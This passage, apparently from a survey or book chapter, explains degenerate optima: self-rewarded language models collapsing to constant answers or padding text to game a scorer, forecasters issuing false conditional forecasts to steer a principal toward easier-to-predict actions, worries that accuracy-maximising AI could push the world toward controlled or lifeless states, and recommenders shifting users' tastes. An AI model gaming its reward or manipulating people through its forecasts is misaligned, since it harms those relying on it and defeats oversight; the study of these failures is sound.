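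Whether training collapses depends heavily on the number of problems. He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. With 32 or 128 problems it remained stable, but with 512 or more the reward rose while accuracy fell. When they repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, training on 32 problems never collapsed and training on 512 always did.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the small runs are safe because they reach a harmless optimum first. As in Wang's experiments, the model learns from how each response's reward compares with its group's average, so it learns nothing more from a question once all its responses agree. On their account, a model trained on 30 questions soon reaches agreement on each one separately, and training effectively stops. With thousands of questions, the model keeps meeting new ones on which its responses disagree,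 and it becomes worthwhile to find a single answer it can give to all of them. A study by He and colleagues also found that a model trained on 32 problems moved only about half as far from its original behaviour as one trained on 512.

Training remained stable even when He et al. used 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. The model came to give these wrong answers consistently, yet its accuracy on two other sets of competition problems improved. The sharpening apparently carried over to questions where its initial answers were better. This makes the method fairly safe for adapting a model to a small batch of questions, although the model may still become confidently wrong about some of them.

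The starting model also affects how soon training collapses. On the DAPO problems, the fraction of rewards that matched the answer key fell to almost zero by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. A version of the Qwen model with further training on worked reasoning stayed above 80% throughout. He et al. used the time to collapse as a test of how much a model would gain from ordinary training with an answer key. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse gained more, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the ordinary training.

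Rahman and colleagues used the same dependence to make majority-vote training work on a model where it had failed. Before the vote training, they trained Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 maths problems with written-out reasoning. The model then improved under the vote, and improved more if it had first been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Training it on the same problems with only the final solutions didn't work. This kind of preparation improves the model's initial predictions, so sharpening them helps more, but it doesn't change the reward.

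### Which remedies change the reward

One way to judge a remedy is to ask how much a model would earn under it by answering 0 to everything:

| Remedy | Reward for always answering 0 |
|---|---|
| Stopping early | Full |
| Easier questions, or only those with a clear majority | Full |
| Votes from a reworded question | Full |
| Votes from a slowly updated copy | Low at first, full once the copy has changed too |
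| A bonus for novelty | Full for consistency, plus any bonus for unusual wording |
| Fixed votes from the original model | Only where the original majority was 0 |
| A program that checks answers | Only where 0 is right |

Stopping training early works well in practice. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the DAPO problems, with their answers, and found that accuracy on these peaked at nearly the same step as accuracy on the other tests. Stopping at that peak keeps most of the gain and requires only a small answer key, but it doesn't let the model keep improving afterward.

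The same team delayed the collapse by keeping only the easiest third of the problems. They could choose these without an answer key by taking the questions with the largest majorities, and the model then trained for three passes without exploiting the reward. But agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, and He and colleagues easily found questions on which more than 40% of the model's answers were the same wrong answer. Requiring a minimum majority would also not stop a collapsed model, because its answers all agree.

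In one version of *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the model answers two wordings of each question, and the majority answer to each wording becomes the label for the other. On school word problems, Qwen3-8B-Base reached 93.7% with this method, compared with 89.8% for ordinary majority voting and 87.3% for training with the answer key. On harder competition problems, training with the answer key did best at 82.6%, followed by this method at 81.2% and majority voting at 79.8%. Rewording should expose answers that depend on a question's surface details, but it can't expose a model that answers 0 to both wordings, because the two answers match.

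Their other version takes its votes from a teacher, a slowly updated running average of the model's past versions, much like the one that prevented collapse in Grill and colleagues' image experiments. A model that suddenly started answering 0 would lose reward, because the teacher would still vote for 68.4 grams. But if the teacher took 1% of its weights from the current model at each update, then after 100 updates about 63% of it would come from versions newer than the one it started with. If the model drifted gradually towards a constant answer, the teacher could therefore drift too. The researchers slow the teacher's updates as training goes on, which makes this harder.

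Novelty terms have a different weakness because they may reward random text. The reward in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) depends on the reasoning steps as well as the final answer. A response scores well if, at most steps, the model already finds that response's final answer more likely than the answers other responses reached. A curiosity bonus then favours less predictable wording. On one set of competition problems, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 68.2%, slightly above the 67.8% for majority voting. The paper notes that always answering 0 fools a majority vote. Doing so would also earn a perfect consistency score by definition, because there would be no rival answers. The curiosity bonus would discourage endless repetition, but it could encourage the sort of collapse Shafayat and colleagues saw, in which the model writes random text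 before a constant answer.

Freezing the labels removes the incentive to give the same answer to every question, because the fixed labels vary. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every question and then trained against those answers. Training became stable, and accuracy was comparable to training with the changing vote. However, wrong labels are never corrected, so the model learns its original mistakes.

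By contrast, when Zhao and colleagues used the frozen original model to measure self-certainty, the model in training learned, after about 100 updates, to append an extra problem that it had already solved. This raised its score, but accuracy collapsed. The padding worked because a fixed scorer gives a score to any text, unlike a fixed label, which matches only one answer per question.

The last remedy is to check the answer itself. He and colleagues tried this with Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 37 from 3, 5 and 8. Finding 8 × 5 − 3 takes some searching, but checking it is easy. They had the model judge whether its solutions were correct. Around training step 200, it began to exploit its own judgement and the judgements became less accurate, but they recovered, and the share of puzzles it really solved kept rising. For a version of the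 model already trained to follow instructions, that share rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. The version without that training succeeded with only one of the two wordings used to ask for a judgement.

He et al. class this as an external reward, but the model still checks its own answers, so it would get the maximum reward by approving all of them. A program that calculates the sum would reject an incorrect answer of 0 however confident the model was. Similar programs can run code against tests or check formal proofs, and they don't become less reliable as the model changes. No such program exists for most questions about medicine, law or policy, and answer keys for these are also hard to write.

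## Predictors that score better when the world is easier to predict

Forecasts can be scored against later events, without a written answer key. But people act on forecasts, and their actions can change those events. In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, posted on the forum LessWrong in October 2019, a machine built only to predict accurately ends up interfering with the world. For example, if it announces that stocks will rise, people buy them, which makes them rise.

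When a forecast influences the outcome it predicts, its accuracy can be worth very little. Suppose a grocer gets a forecast of bread sales and orders exactly that many loaves. If the forecast is 50 and 100 customers each want a loaf, the shop sells 50 and turns away the other 50 customers, so the forecast is perfectly accurate.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a forecast performatively stable if it is the best one for the outcomes it produces, so that retraining on those outcomes would leave it unchanged. A performatively optimal forecast has the lowest error of all possible forecasts when each is scored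 on the outcomes it produces.

They illustrate the difference with a biased coin. With some made-up figures, let the chance of heads be

60% + 0.2 × (forecast − 50%)

A forecast of 62.5% is stable, because the chance of heads is then exactly 62.5%. Its average squared error is 0.2344. A forecast of 66.7% raises the chance of heads to only 63.3%, so it is off by more than three percentage points, but its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.2333. The error is lower because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more biased, and therefore easier to predict.

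Social scientists had already asked whether a public forecast could be correct if people react to it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, recounts that Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, answered yes in 1954. If the outcome varies continuously with the forecast and stays within fixed limits, at least one forecast, called a fixed point, will still be correct after it is announced.

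The fixed point is not necessarily a good outcome. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately when forecasts are tested statistically rather than one at a time. He also shows that the resulting predictions are often undesirable.

### The assumption behind honest scoring

The usual way to get honest forecasts is to reward them with a proper scoring rule. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, write S(p, q) for the average score of a forecast p when the true probabilities are q. A rule is proper if

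S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for all p and q

and strictly proper if only the honest forecast reaches the maximum. One strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is minus the surprise of what happened.

The guarantee holds q fixed while p varies. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and quotes a paper by McCarthy from 1956 that spelled it out: "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". (The principal is the person who asks for the forecast.)

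A forecaster who can influence the outcome has a reason to make its odds more extreme, because some values of q give higher expected scores than others. An honest forecast's average logarithmic score is minus the entropy, so it is −1 bit for a fair coin but −0.47 bits for an event with a 90% chance. Hudson (2025) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that all strictly proper rules give higher expected scores when the true distribution is more extreme. This is harmless in weather forecasting, where a forecaster may score better in a desert than on a rainy island but can't change the weather in either place.

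### Steering a decision with a false forecast

A forecast affects the world mostly through what people do in response, so one could ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. The hospital would ask how likely a patient is to die with treatment and without it, and then decide whether to treat. These conditional forecasts remove the original problem but create another, because the forecaster can now influence which action people choose.

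Hudson explains this with an example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. A principal can take action A, which has a 50% chance of a good outcome, or action B, which has a 25% chance. The principal takes whichever looks better, and the forecaster receives the logarithmic score for the action taken.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Action taken | Real chance of a good outcome | Expected score |
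|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | A | 50% | −1 bit |
| 20% (false) | 25% (true) | B | 25% | −0.81 bits |

In the second row the expected score is 0.25 × log₂ 0.25 + 0.75 × log₂ 0.75 = −0.81. The false forecast halves the principal's chance of success but improves the forecaster's score, because B's outcome, with a 75% chance of failure, is easier to predict than A's, which has even odds. Nobody discovers that the forecast was false, because the false part was about the action the principal didn't take.

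Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule avoids this problem when a single forecaster advises a principal who always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so nobody has to specify which ones are good. Hudson describes two earlier ways around this result. The principal can choose at random, giving every action some chance, but will then sometimes take terrible actions. Alternatively, the forecaster can choose the action and receive a reward proportional to how much the principal values the result. This requires somebody to state the principal's values in full, which a pure predictor was supposed to make unnecessary.

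### The intensive-care threshold

In Hudson's other example, an intensive-care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. The average squared errors for four forecasts are:

| Forecast | Extra care | Patients who die | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 90% | 0.58 |
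| 70% | No | 90% | 0.13 |
| 71% | Yes | 20% | 0.42 |
| 90% | Yes | 20% | 0.65 |

No forecast here equals the mortality rate that results from it, so there is no fixed point. The theorem from 1954 doesn't apply because mortality jumps at the threshold. A forecast of exactly 70% scores best because mortality stays at 90%, and the forecast is as close to that as it can be without triggering extra care.

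Using conditional forecasts doesn't prevent these deaths either. If the forecaster honestly reports a 90% risk of death without care and 20% with it, the unit provides care and the average squared error is 0.16. If the forecaster reports 90% without care and falsely reports 95% with it, the unit withholds care and the error falls to 0.09, but 90 out of 100 such patients die instead of 20.

Hospitals face a related problem with human forecasts. Mayli M., in *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter*, describes a coma patient whose tests predict a poor outcome. Doctors withdraw life-sustaining treatment because of the prediction, and the patient's death confirms it whether or not he would have recovered. This feedback hides mistaken predictions even though no one is gaming a score. Software can make this worse. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes earlier work in which over-reliance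 on a model's predictions raised its false positive rate when it later trained on cases it had already made predictions about.

### How far the best score lies from honesty

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem is not limited to these examples. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where only one forecast is honest and a different forecast scores better. This can happen even when the world dampens the forecast's influence. If one draws the relationship between forecasts and outcomes at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, except possibly where it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

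They also measured the gap in a simulation with five possible outcomes. Across 948 random relationships between forecasts and the resulting probabilities, the best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.10 from the probabilities it produced. That is about the distance produced by moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. These toy relationships provide little evidence about how strongly real forecasts influence events.

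A better scoring rule helps only in simple cases. If there are two possible outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, some rules bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honesty. But the reward for accuracy then varies enormously with the probability, so an expert might gain millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this in a two-outcome model with audits.

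Honesty isn't enough to protect people in any case. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the basis of the forecast p, so the real chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The three honest forecasts of a bank run are 10%, 60% and 90%. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same average squared error, 0.09, although the bank is fairly safe after the first and very likely to suffer a run after the second. Announcing that a run is certain gives the lowest error of any forecast, honest or not. The real chance of a run is then 94.6%, and the error is 0.054. Requiring honesty would rule out that announcement but still permit the 90% forecast.

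### Dead people are easy to predict

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that if a powerful model chose its predictions to be as accurate as possible, it would have a reason to push the world towards highly stable states. They note that "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones". People under tight control are also easier to predict than free people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises the same concern about an AI that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions.

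A forecast can't kill anyone unless people or machines act on it. Because people presumably wouldn't carry out a plan that was forecast to end in disaster, Hubinger and colleagues argue that the model has an incentive to find predictable futures that look good to readers. Readers may also bring about a future that they can see is bad. If a trusted model predicts that a share price will fall, each owner is better off selling, even though the owners as a group would prefer the price to rise.

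### Why ordinary training may be harmless

The discussion above is about which forecast scores best. Whether training finds that forecast is a separate question, as it was with Jueng's grid and its pits, and there is a strong argument that ordinary training doesn't.

Developers usually train a predictor by gradient descent on records of past events. The program compares the model's forecast with a recorded outcome and adjusts the model so that the forecast would have been more accurate. The outcome is fixed in the record, so the calculation has no term for how a different forecast would have changed it. In the intensive-care example, suppose the model forecasts a 70% chance of death, and 90% of the patients die. The adjustment raises the forecast towards 90%, away from the forecast with the best score.

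This kind of training, which researchers call myopic, also does not reward planning. If a model gave a slightly worse forecast today to make tomorrow's events easier to predict, training would correct it for today's error but give it no credit for tomorrow's success.

In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, a reply to Demski's story, John_Maxwell (2019) argued that a learning algorithm looks for patterns in data about itself as it would in any other data. So he guessed that even an advanced predictor would, by default, treat itself as just another object in the world, and he offered $100 for a crisp account of how such a system could go wrong.

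Oesterheld and colleagues give the objection some mathematical support. They show that, under suitable conditions, training leads to honest forecasts if it repeatedly improves the forecast while holding the current outcome probabilities fixed. When there are several honest forecasts, which one training reaches depends partly on the starting point, and not on how predictable each makes the outcome. In the bank example, retraining moves a forecast of 55% down to 10% and a forecast of 65% up to 90%, but it never settles on forecasting a run with certainty.

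In the intensive-care unit, retraining never settles on one forecast. A forecast of 90% mortality triggers extra care, so only 20% die. The retrained model then predicts 20%, the unit withholds the extra care, and 90% die. If the rounds are equally large, average mortality is 55%, so fewer patients die than if retraining had found the optimal forecast, under which 90% die.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) extends the reassurance to models that strongly influence the outcomes they predict, although their predictions can be inaccurate. The outcome is partly a stable signal, such as a video's quality, and partly an effect of the prediction, such as the extra viewing when a platform promotes the video. If quality accounts for 10 minutes of viewing for one video and 5 for another, and each predicted minute adds 1.5 real ones, plain retraining would make the predictions grow without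 limit. With a suitable penalty on large predictions, they settle at 20 and 10 minutes, in proportion to quality. People then watch for 40 and 20 minutes, so the model ranks the videos correctly but predicts only half of each viewing time.

### How the incentive could return

The objection covers one way of building a predictor. Hudson lists four routes by which a model could still come to choose forecasts for their effects:

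1. The model searches. It considers several possible forecasts, estimates the score that each would receive, and outputs the best. Designers might build this in, or the model might learn to do it.
2. Something other than gradient descent selects among models. A developer might train many versions and keep the most successful, or companies with higher-scoring predictors might drive out their competitors.
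3. The model generalises unexpectedly. It learns from historical data that it couldn't influence, and then makes forecasts that people act on.
4. Developers build powerful models by some process other than gradient-based updating.

The second route doesn't require the model to be intelligent. Suppose a hospital chain tries four versions of its software, one for each forecast in the intensive-care table, and keeps the version with the lowest error, which is the one that forecasts 70%. This can happen even if every version was trained entirely myopically and nobody involved understands why that one did best.

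Hubinger and colleagues explain why the third route is hard to rule out. Historical data contains no case in which the model's forecast could have changed the outcome, so training neither rewards nor discourages taking that influence into account. A model that accounts for its influence and one that ignores it would fit the data equally well.

The boundary between ordinary training and reinforcement learning is not always clear. One reader replied to John_Maxwell that a predictor rewarded for its accuracy on live events could learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts, because its reward would depend on how its forecasts changed those events. John_Maxwell agreed that this would be closer to reinforcement learning, and said he had a different design in mind.

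A forecaster can drift towards predictability even if it never plans ahead or considers its own influence. Suppose it names one of two outcomes, A or B, each day, with a probability equal to that outcome's share of the record so far. If it names A, A follows 99% of the time and B follows 1% of the time, but if it names B, B always follows. When half the record is B, the next outcome is B with a probability of 50.5%. The record slowly fills with B, the outcome it forecasts most reliably.

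Scientist AI, a proposal that develops Bengio's idea of a disinterested scientist, is designed to close the second route through what its developers call consequence-invariant training. According to *AI Safety* (2026), the predictor can forecast how an action might change the world, but causing that change doesn't improve its training score. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) explains that this rules out even choosing among saved versions of the model by their errors after deployment, because doing so would create pressure to steer the world. The paper also considers whether chance or an unintended goal inside the model could still make it dangerous.

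The rule is sound, but developers have good reasons to break it. Hardt describes periodic retraining on new data as the way to cope in all applications, and a company that never checked its predictor against live results wouldn't notice when it stopped working. The myopic-training objection therefore seems right about a single step of gradient descent on old records, but much weaker as a description of how companies maintain a predictor over several years.

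### Two predictors in competition

Hudson's own solution changes the score. The principal asks two or more predictors for conditional forecasts, and scores each one by how much it beats the others:

Sᵢ = sᵢ − average of the other predictors' scores

Here sᵢ is predictor i's score under an ordinary strictly proper rule for the action taken. After the subtraction, the predictors' scores always add up to zero. If a false forecast leads the principal to choose an action that is easier to predict, the other predictors' scores rise too, and the subtraction cancels the gain.

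The principal also needs a rule for handling disagreement. In Hudson's main version, the principal considers only the most favourable forecast for each action, and then takes the action that looks best. The earlier example with actions A and B works out as follows if both predictors are honest about B:

| Predictor 1 on A | Predictor 2 on A | Action taken | Score of 1 | Score of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
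| 50% (true) | 50% (true) | A | 0 | 0 |
| 20% (false) | 50% (true) | A | −0.32 bits | +0.32 bits |
| 20% (false) | 20% (false) | B | 0 | 0 |

A lone false forecast no longer changes the decision, and it loses points. If both predictors give false forecasts about A, the principal does choose B, but this isn't stable because either predictor could gain 0.32 bits by switching to a truthful forecast. Exaggerating B's chances also fails, because a predictor that gives B a 60% chance of success gets B chosen but loses 0.36 bits to an honest rival.

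Hudson proves that with at least two predictors, honest reporting is an equilibrium, so no predictor can do better by changing its own report. In every equilibrium, the principal takes the action they would prefer if they knew the truth. In the intensive-care unit, the patients therefore get the extra care. He also proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones of this kind can achieve the result for all consistent preferences, so this incentive for honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

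Honesty is guaranteed to score strictly better only in forecasts about the action taken. If B is not taken, predictors could report 10% for it instead of 25% without losing anything, because nobody tests that forecast. If the principal chooses at random among several acceptable actions, honesty becomes strictly better for all of those actions.

The problem can return if the listed actions are vague. If a diner asks which restaurant to visit but not what to order, a prediction that they won't enjoy the meal might lead them to order something cheap. More detailed actions reduce this influence, and Hudson shows that they needn't require many more comparisons. A principal who halves the list each time can find the best of 1,000 actions in about ten comparisons.

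He tested the method in a toy environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and a simulated principal. To maximise the incentive to manipulate, he made training account for the effect of each forecast on the principal's choice. Without the zero-sum score, models became better at predicting the outcome of whichever action the principal took, but their predictions across all actions improved at first and then got worse. The principal's results stopped improving at the same time. With the zero-sum score, both kinds of accuracy and the principal's results continued to improve.

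In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. A zero-sum version that compared two slightly different forecasts from the same model removed the manipulation faster and more fully than only removing the incentive. He suggests that the small differences between the forecasts helped the model move away from manipulation, by rewarding the more accurate forecast when the principal acted on it.

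The main theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. In the experiments, slightly different forecasts didn't cause dishonesty, but predictors with very different information remain to be studied. The method also relies on each predictor trying to beat the others. Two copies that always made the same false forecast would each score 0, as if both were honest, so the score alone gives them no reason to switch to honesty together. Honest forecasts also help the principal pursue any goal. For example, a government that wanted a docile population could use accurate conditional forecasts to find the policy most likely to produce one.

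### Forecasts that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a different solution in 2017, the counterfactual oracle. This design randomly hides some forecasts from everyone and scores the predictor only on those. Since nobody reads the forecasts that are scored, the predictor gains nothing by manipulating readers.

In the intensive-care unit, a forecast that staff don't see triggers no extra care, so the best forecast is the true 90% risk of death. When staff see that figure for other patients, they provide the extra care and mortality falls to 20%. This method needs only one predictor, but some patients have to go without the extra care so that forecasts can be scored against outcomes they didn't affect. If the unit hides one forecast in 100, about seven more of every 1,000 such patients will die than if all had received the extra care. The forecasts also describe what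 happens when nobody reads them, which is less useful for traffic or share prices, where people want to know what will happen after everyone has reacted.

Hubinger and colleagues discuss a related approach, in which people ask a model to predict a world where the random number led them to ignore its forecast. They worry that the model might explain such an unlikely event by supposing that a deceptive AI had tampered with the number. Other AI systems might also anticipate the hidden forecast and act on it, which would restore its influence. They therefore think people would probably have to ask for predictions about worlds without any powerful AI systems.

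## Whether recommenders and chatbots make people more alike or more predictable

A recommender, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products a person sees, can't hide its forecasts like this, because it works by showing people what it predicts they will click. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that this lets the software succeed by changing people as well as by predicting them. In his book *Human Compatible*, quoted at length in the forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, he says that the way to get the most clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He thinks this is already happening, and that it favours extreme political views because people who hold them tend to click more predictably.

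Suppose a user wants to read about politics on half of all days and about sport on the other half, and clicks only on what she wants that day. A recommender that shows her one item a day, and can't tell which kind of day it is, gets about 50 clicks in 100 days. If she comes to want politics on 90 days out of 100, it can get 90 clicks by always showing her politics. (Predictability alone earns nothing, since a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable too.)

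According to the forum post, a sufficiently sophisticated system would make people more predictable, but current ones probably don't, because doing so is hard and would probably gain little compared with showing people what they already like. One commenter pointed out that Facebook had at least experimented with reinforcement learning to adjust its notifications, which suggests some planning ahead.

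### Three effects that are easy to confuse

Users can become more predictable, they can become more alike, or their tastes can shift. Any of these can happen without the other two. In this made-up example, Ann and Ben each click on one story a day, about either politics or sport:

| | Ann clicks politics | Ben clicks politics | Uncertainty about each one's next click | Chance that their next clicks match |
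|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | 20% | 0.72 bits | 32% |
| More predictable, less alike | 100% | 0% | 0 bits | 0% |
| More alike, less predictable | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 50% |
| Tastes swapped | 20% | 80% | 0.72 bits | 32% |

Russell claims that recommenders make people more predictable by shifting their tastes. This doesn't require people to become more alike, and the two perfectly predictable readers in the table have nothing in common. So a study that finds everybody watching the same films, or the opposite, is not evidence for or against his claim.

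If a recommender gets more clicks from users it has made predictable, predictable users are a degenerate optimum of the click objective. People becoming more alike only because many of them use the same tool may be just as unwelcome, but it isn't a degenerate optimum, because the objective doesn't reward it.

### Systems that change their own data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, gave the name "auto-induced distributional shift" to changes that an algorithm's own behaviour causes in the data it later receives. Such changes can be good, as when an effective collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts.

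To find out which training methods exploit such shifts, they built a simple test. A program repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Each is 0 on average, so 0 is the most accurate guess for both. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, always guessing 0 gives an average squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per round. Always guessing just over 0.5 for the second number raises the error on that number to about 1.25 but removes the error on the first, so the total falls to about 1.25.

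Programs trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to make the bad guess, as expected from the argument about myopic training in the previous section. The team then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to make the bad guess, even though the team had added only the selection among copies and kept the same measure of success. Hudson expected this kind of selection to be one of the ways the incentive would return.

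A second test showed that selection isn't always necessary. An agent plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating loses it half a point now and earns it a full point in the next round, so an agent trained only on the current round's reward should never cooperate. In three of five runs, an agent trained by Q-learning, a standard method, with no selection among copies, cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it mostly tried cooperating in rounds when it was also receiving the point for having cooperated before, and it credited that point to the current move instead of the previous one.

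The researchers also simulated a news site where showing readers a topic increases their interest in it, and readers who like what they see return more often. Interests and readership therefore drift under any recommender. Population-based training made both drift faster and made readers' interests change more overall. Among recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, those trained this way caused more drift than equally accurate ordinary ones. After a few hundred steps, the readers were typically all of one type. A recommender can thus become more accurate by losing the readers it predicts poorly, without changing anyone's interests.

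Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy they call context swapping. It rotates the copies among separate environments, so that if one copy makes its environment more predictable, another copy benefits. This reduced the bad behaviour in the two simple tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, but it didn't work on the simulated news site, the case most like a real product.

### Interests that feed on themselves

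Users may become more predictable even if the recommender has no reason to make them so. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, describe a user's interest in an item by a number μ, which can be positive or negative. When the item appears, the user clicks on it with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ))

In the simplest case, μ rises by a small amount δ each time the user clicks and falls by δ each time the user ignores the item, so the average change per showing is δ(2p − 1). At μ = 0 the user clicks half the time, and μ stays the same on average. At μ = 1 the user clicks 73% of the time, so μ rises by an average of 0.46δ per showing, and at μ = −1 it falls by the same amount. Mild interests and dislikes therefore tend to become strong ones. By μ = 3 the user clicks 95% of the time, and the uncertainty about each click has fallen to 0.28 bits,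 from 1 bit at μ = 0.

They prove that, under mild conditions, a user's interest in an item that keeps appearing will eventually move arbitrarily far from where it began. In their simulations, this happened slowly even when the recommender chose items at random, and faster the more the recommender knew about the user. It happened fastest when the recommender always showed the items whose appeal could grow most quickly, and that policy also earned the most clicks in the long run. For a user like this, Russell is right about the click objective, because the policy that scores best also drives the user's interests to extremes fastest.

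Their suggested remedy is to keep adding new items, so that no item has to appear indefinitely. How much real users need this depends on whether their interests are self-reinforcing. According to a review of the psychology in *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), choosing something makes people value it more, but mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. People can also resist recommenders. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models users who respond to a recommender by consuming less, and cites surveys in which people report dealing with recommenders strategically.

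### A simulation in which predictable users pay

Russell worked on the most direct test of his argument, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). The researchers simulated users whose tastes drift towards whatever they expect the recommender to offer. They made users with certain tastes choose less randomly, so that a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those tastes. They then compared a myopic recommender, which considers only the next choice, with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over ten consecutive choices.

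They scored each recommender's results in three ways. The first score uses the tastes that users had at the time of each choice. The other two ask how much the same choices would have been worth to users with their original tastes, or with the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random:

| Recommender | Current tastes (engagement) | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
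|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one by concentrating users' tastes in one place. Judged by users' original tastes, their eventual choices had slightly negative value. The myopic recommender shifted tastes in the same direction but less far, so making a recommender myopic reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

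The penalty in the last row lowers a recommender's score when users choose things that would have been a poor match for their original or undisturbed tastes. The penalty worked, but engagement fell by 30%, to below the myopic recommender's level. A company that earns money from engagement would have to give up some revenue to use it. Carroll and colleagues also warn against penalising every departure from people's original tastes, because a recommender might then act to prevent any change, as some simulated agents in an earlier section did when they froze whatever moved.

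The simulation shows that a recommender can learn to do what Russell describes if it is rewarded for doing so. It can't show that real platforms reward this behaviour, because the researchers built the reward into the simulation. They noted at the time that nobody had measured how much of this manipulation happens in practice.

### More alike without any change of taste

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates 100 users whose preferences never change. Each user consumes one item at a time, chosen partly by preference and partly by how high the recommender ranks it. The paper measures how much more or less similar users' choices overlap than they would under ideal recommendations. Some overlap is desirable, because people with similar tastes should like similar things.

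When a recommender was trained only once, the overlap rose a little above the ideal and then returned to it. When it was retrained at every step, the overlap kept growing, but users got no corresponding benefit. This happened with all four of the realistic recommenders tested. The users who got the least value from their choices had generally moved furthest towards their nearest neighbour's behaviour.

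None of these recommenders was rewarded for making users alike. They were designed to estimate what each user would enjoy, but they learned from clicks that their own earlier rankings had influenced, so their estimates partly reflected that influence instead of users' tastes. The increased similarity is a by-product of this faulty data, and correcting the data should help. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues reweighted the data during repeated training, which increased users' benefit and made them less alike.

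The strength of the effect seems to depend on what people are choosing. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used real purchase records of 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records of 366 users of the music site Last.fm to simulate two years of choices under eight recommenders, retrained monthly. When users went from ignoring recommendations to always following them, the overlap between Amazon customers' purchases more than doubled under three of the recommenders. In the Last.fm data, which had far more items and fewer people, overlap rose by at most about 15%. In one Amazon simulation, raising the share of choices that followed recommendations from 20% to 80% increased coffee purchases by 36% and cut electrical outlet purchases by 86%.

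They also report that each simulated user's consumption became less varied over time, whatever share of choices followed recommendations, from 0 to 100%. Since this happened even when nobody followed the recommender, the recommender can't be the whole explanation. The way the simulation models independent choices may be partly responsible, since it draws 40% of the options from what the user has bought before and another 40% from what is generally popular.

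### Experiments on real users

The largest recent experiment found that better recommendations made viewing slightly more varied. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), Aridor, Chou and colleagues, who all worked for Netflix during the project, analysed 8.6 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. Some subscribers had a recommender frozen at the start of the test, while the others received every improvement Netflix released. Those who received the improvements watched 0.37% more hours and 1.2% more distinct titles, and their score on a standard index of how concentrated viewing is on a few titles was 1.2% lower. Their viewing shifted away from the biggest hits, mostly towards moderately popular titles.

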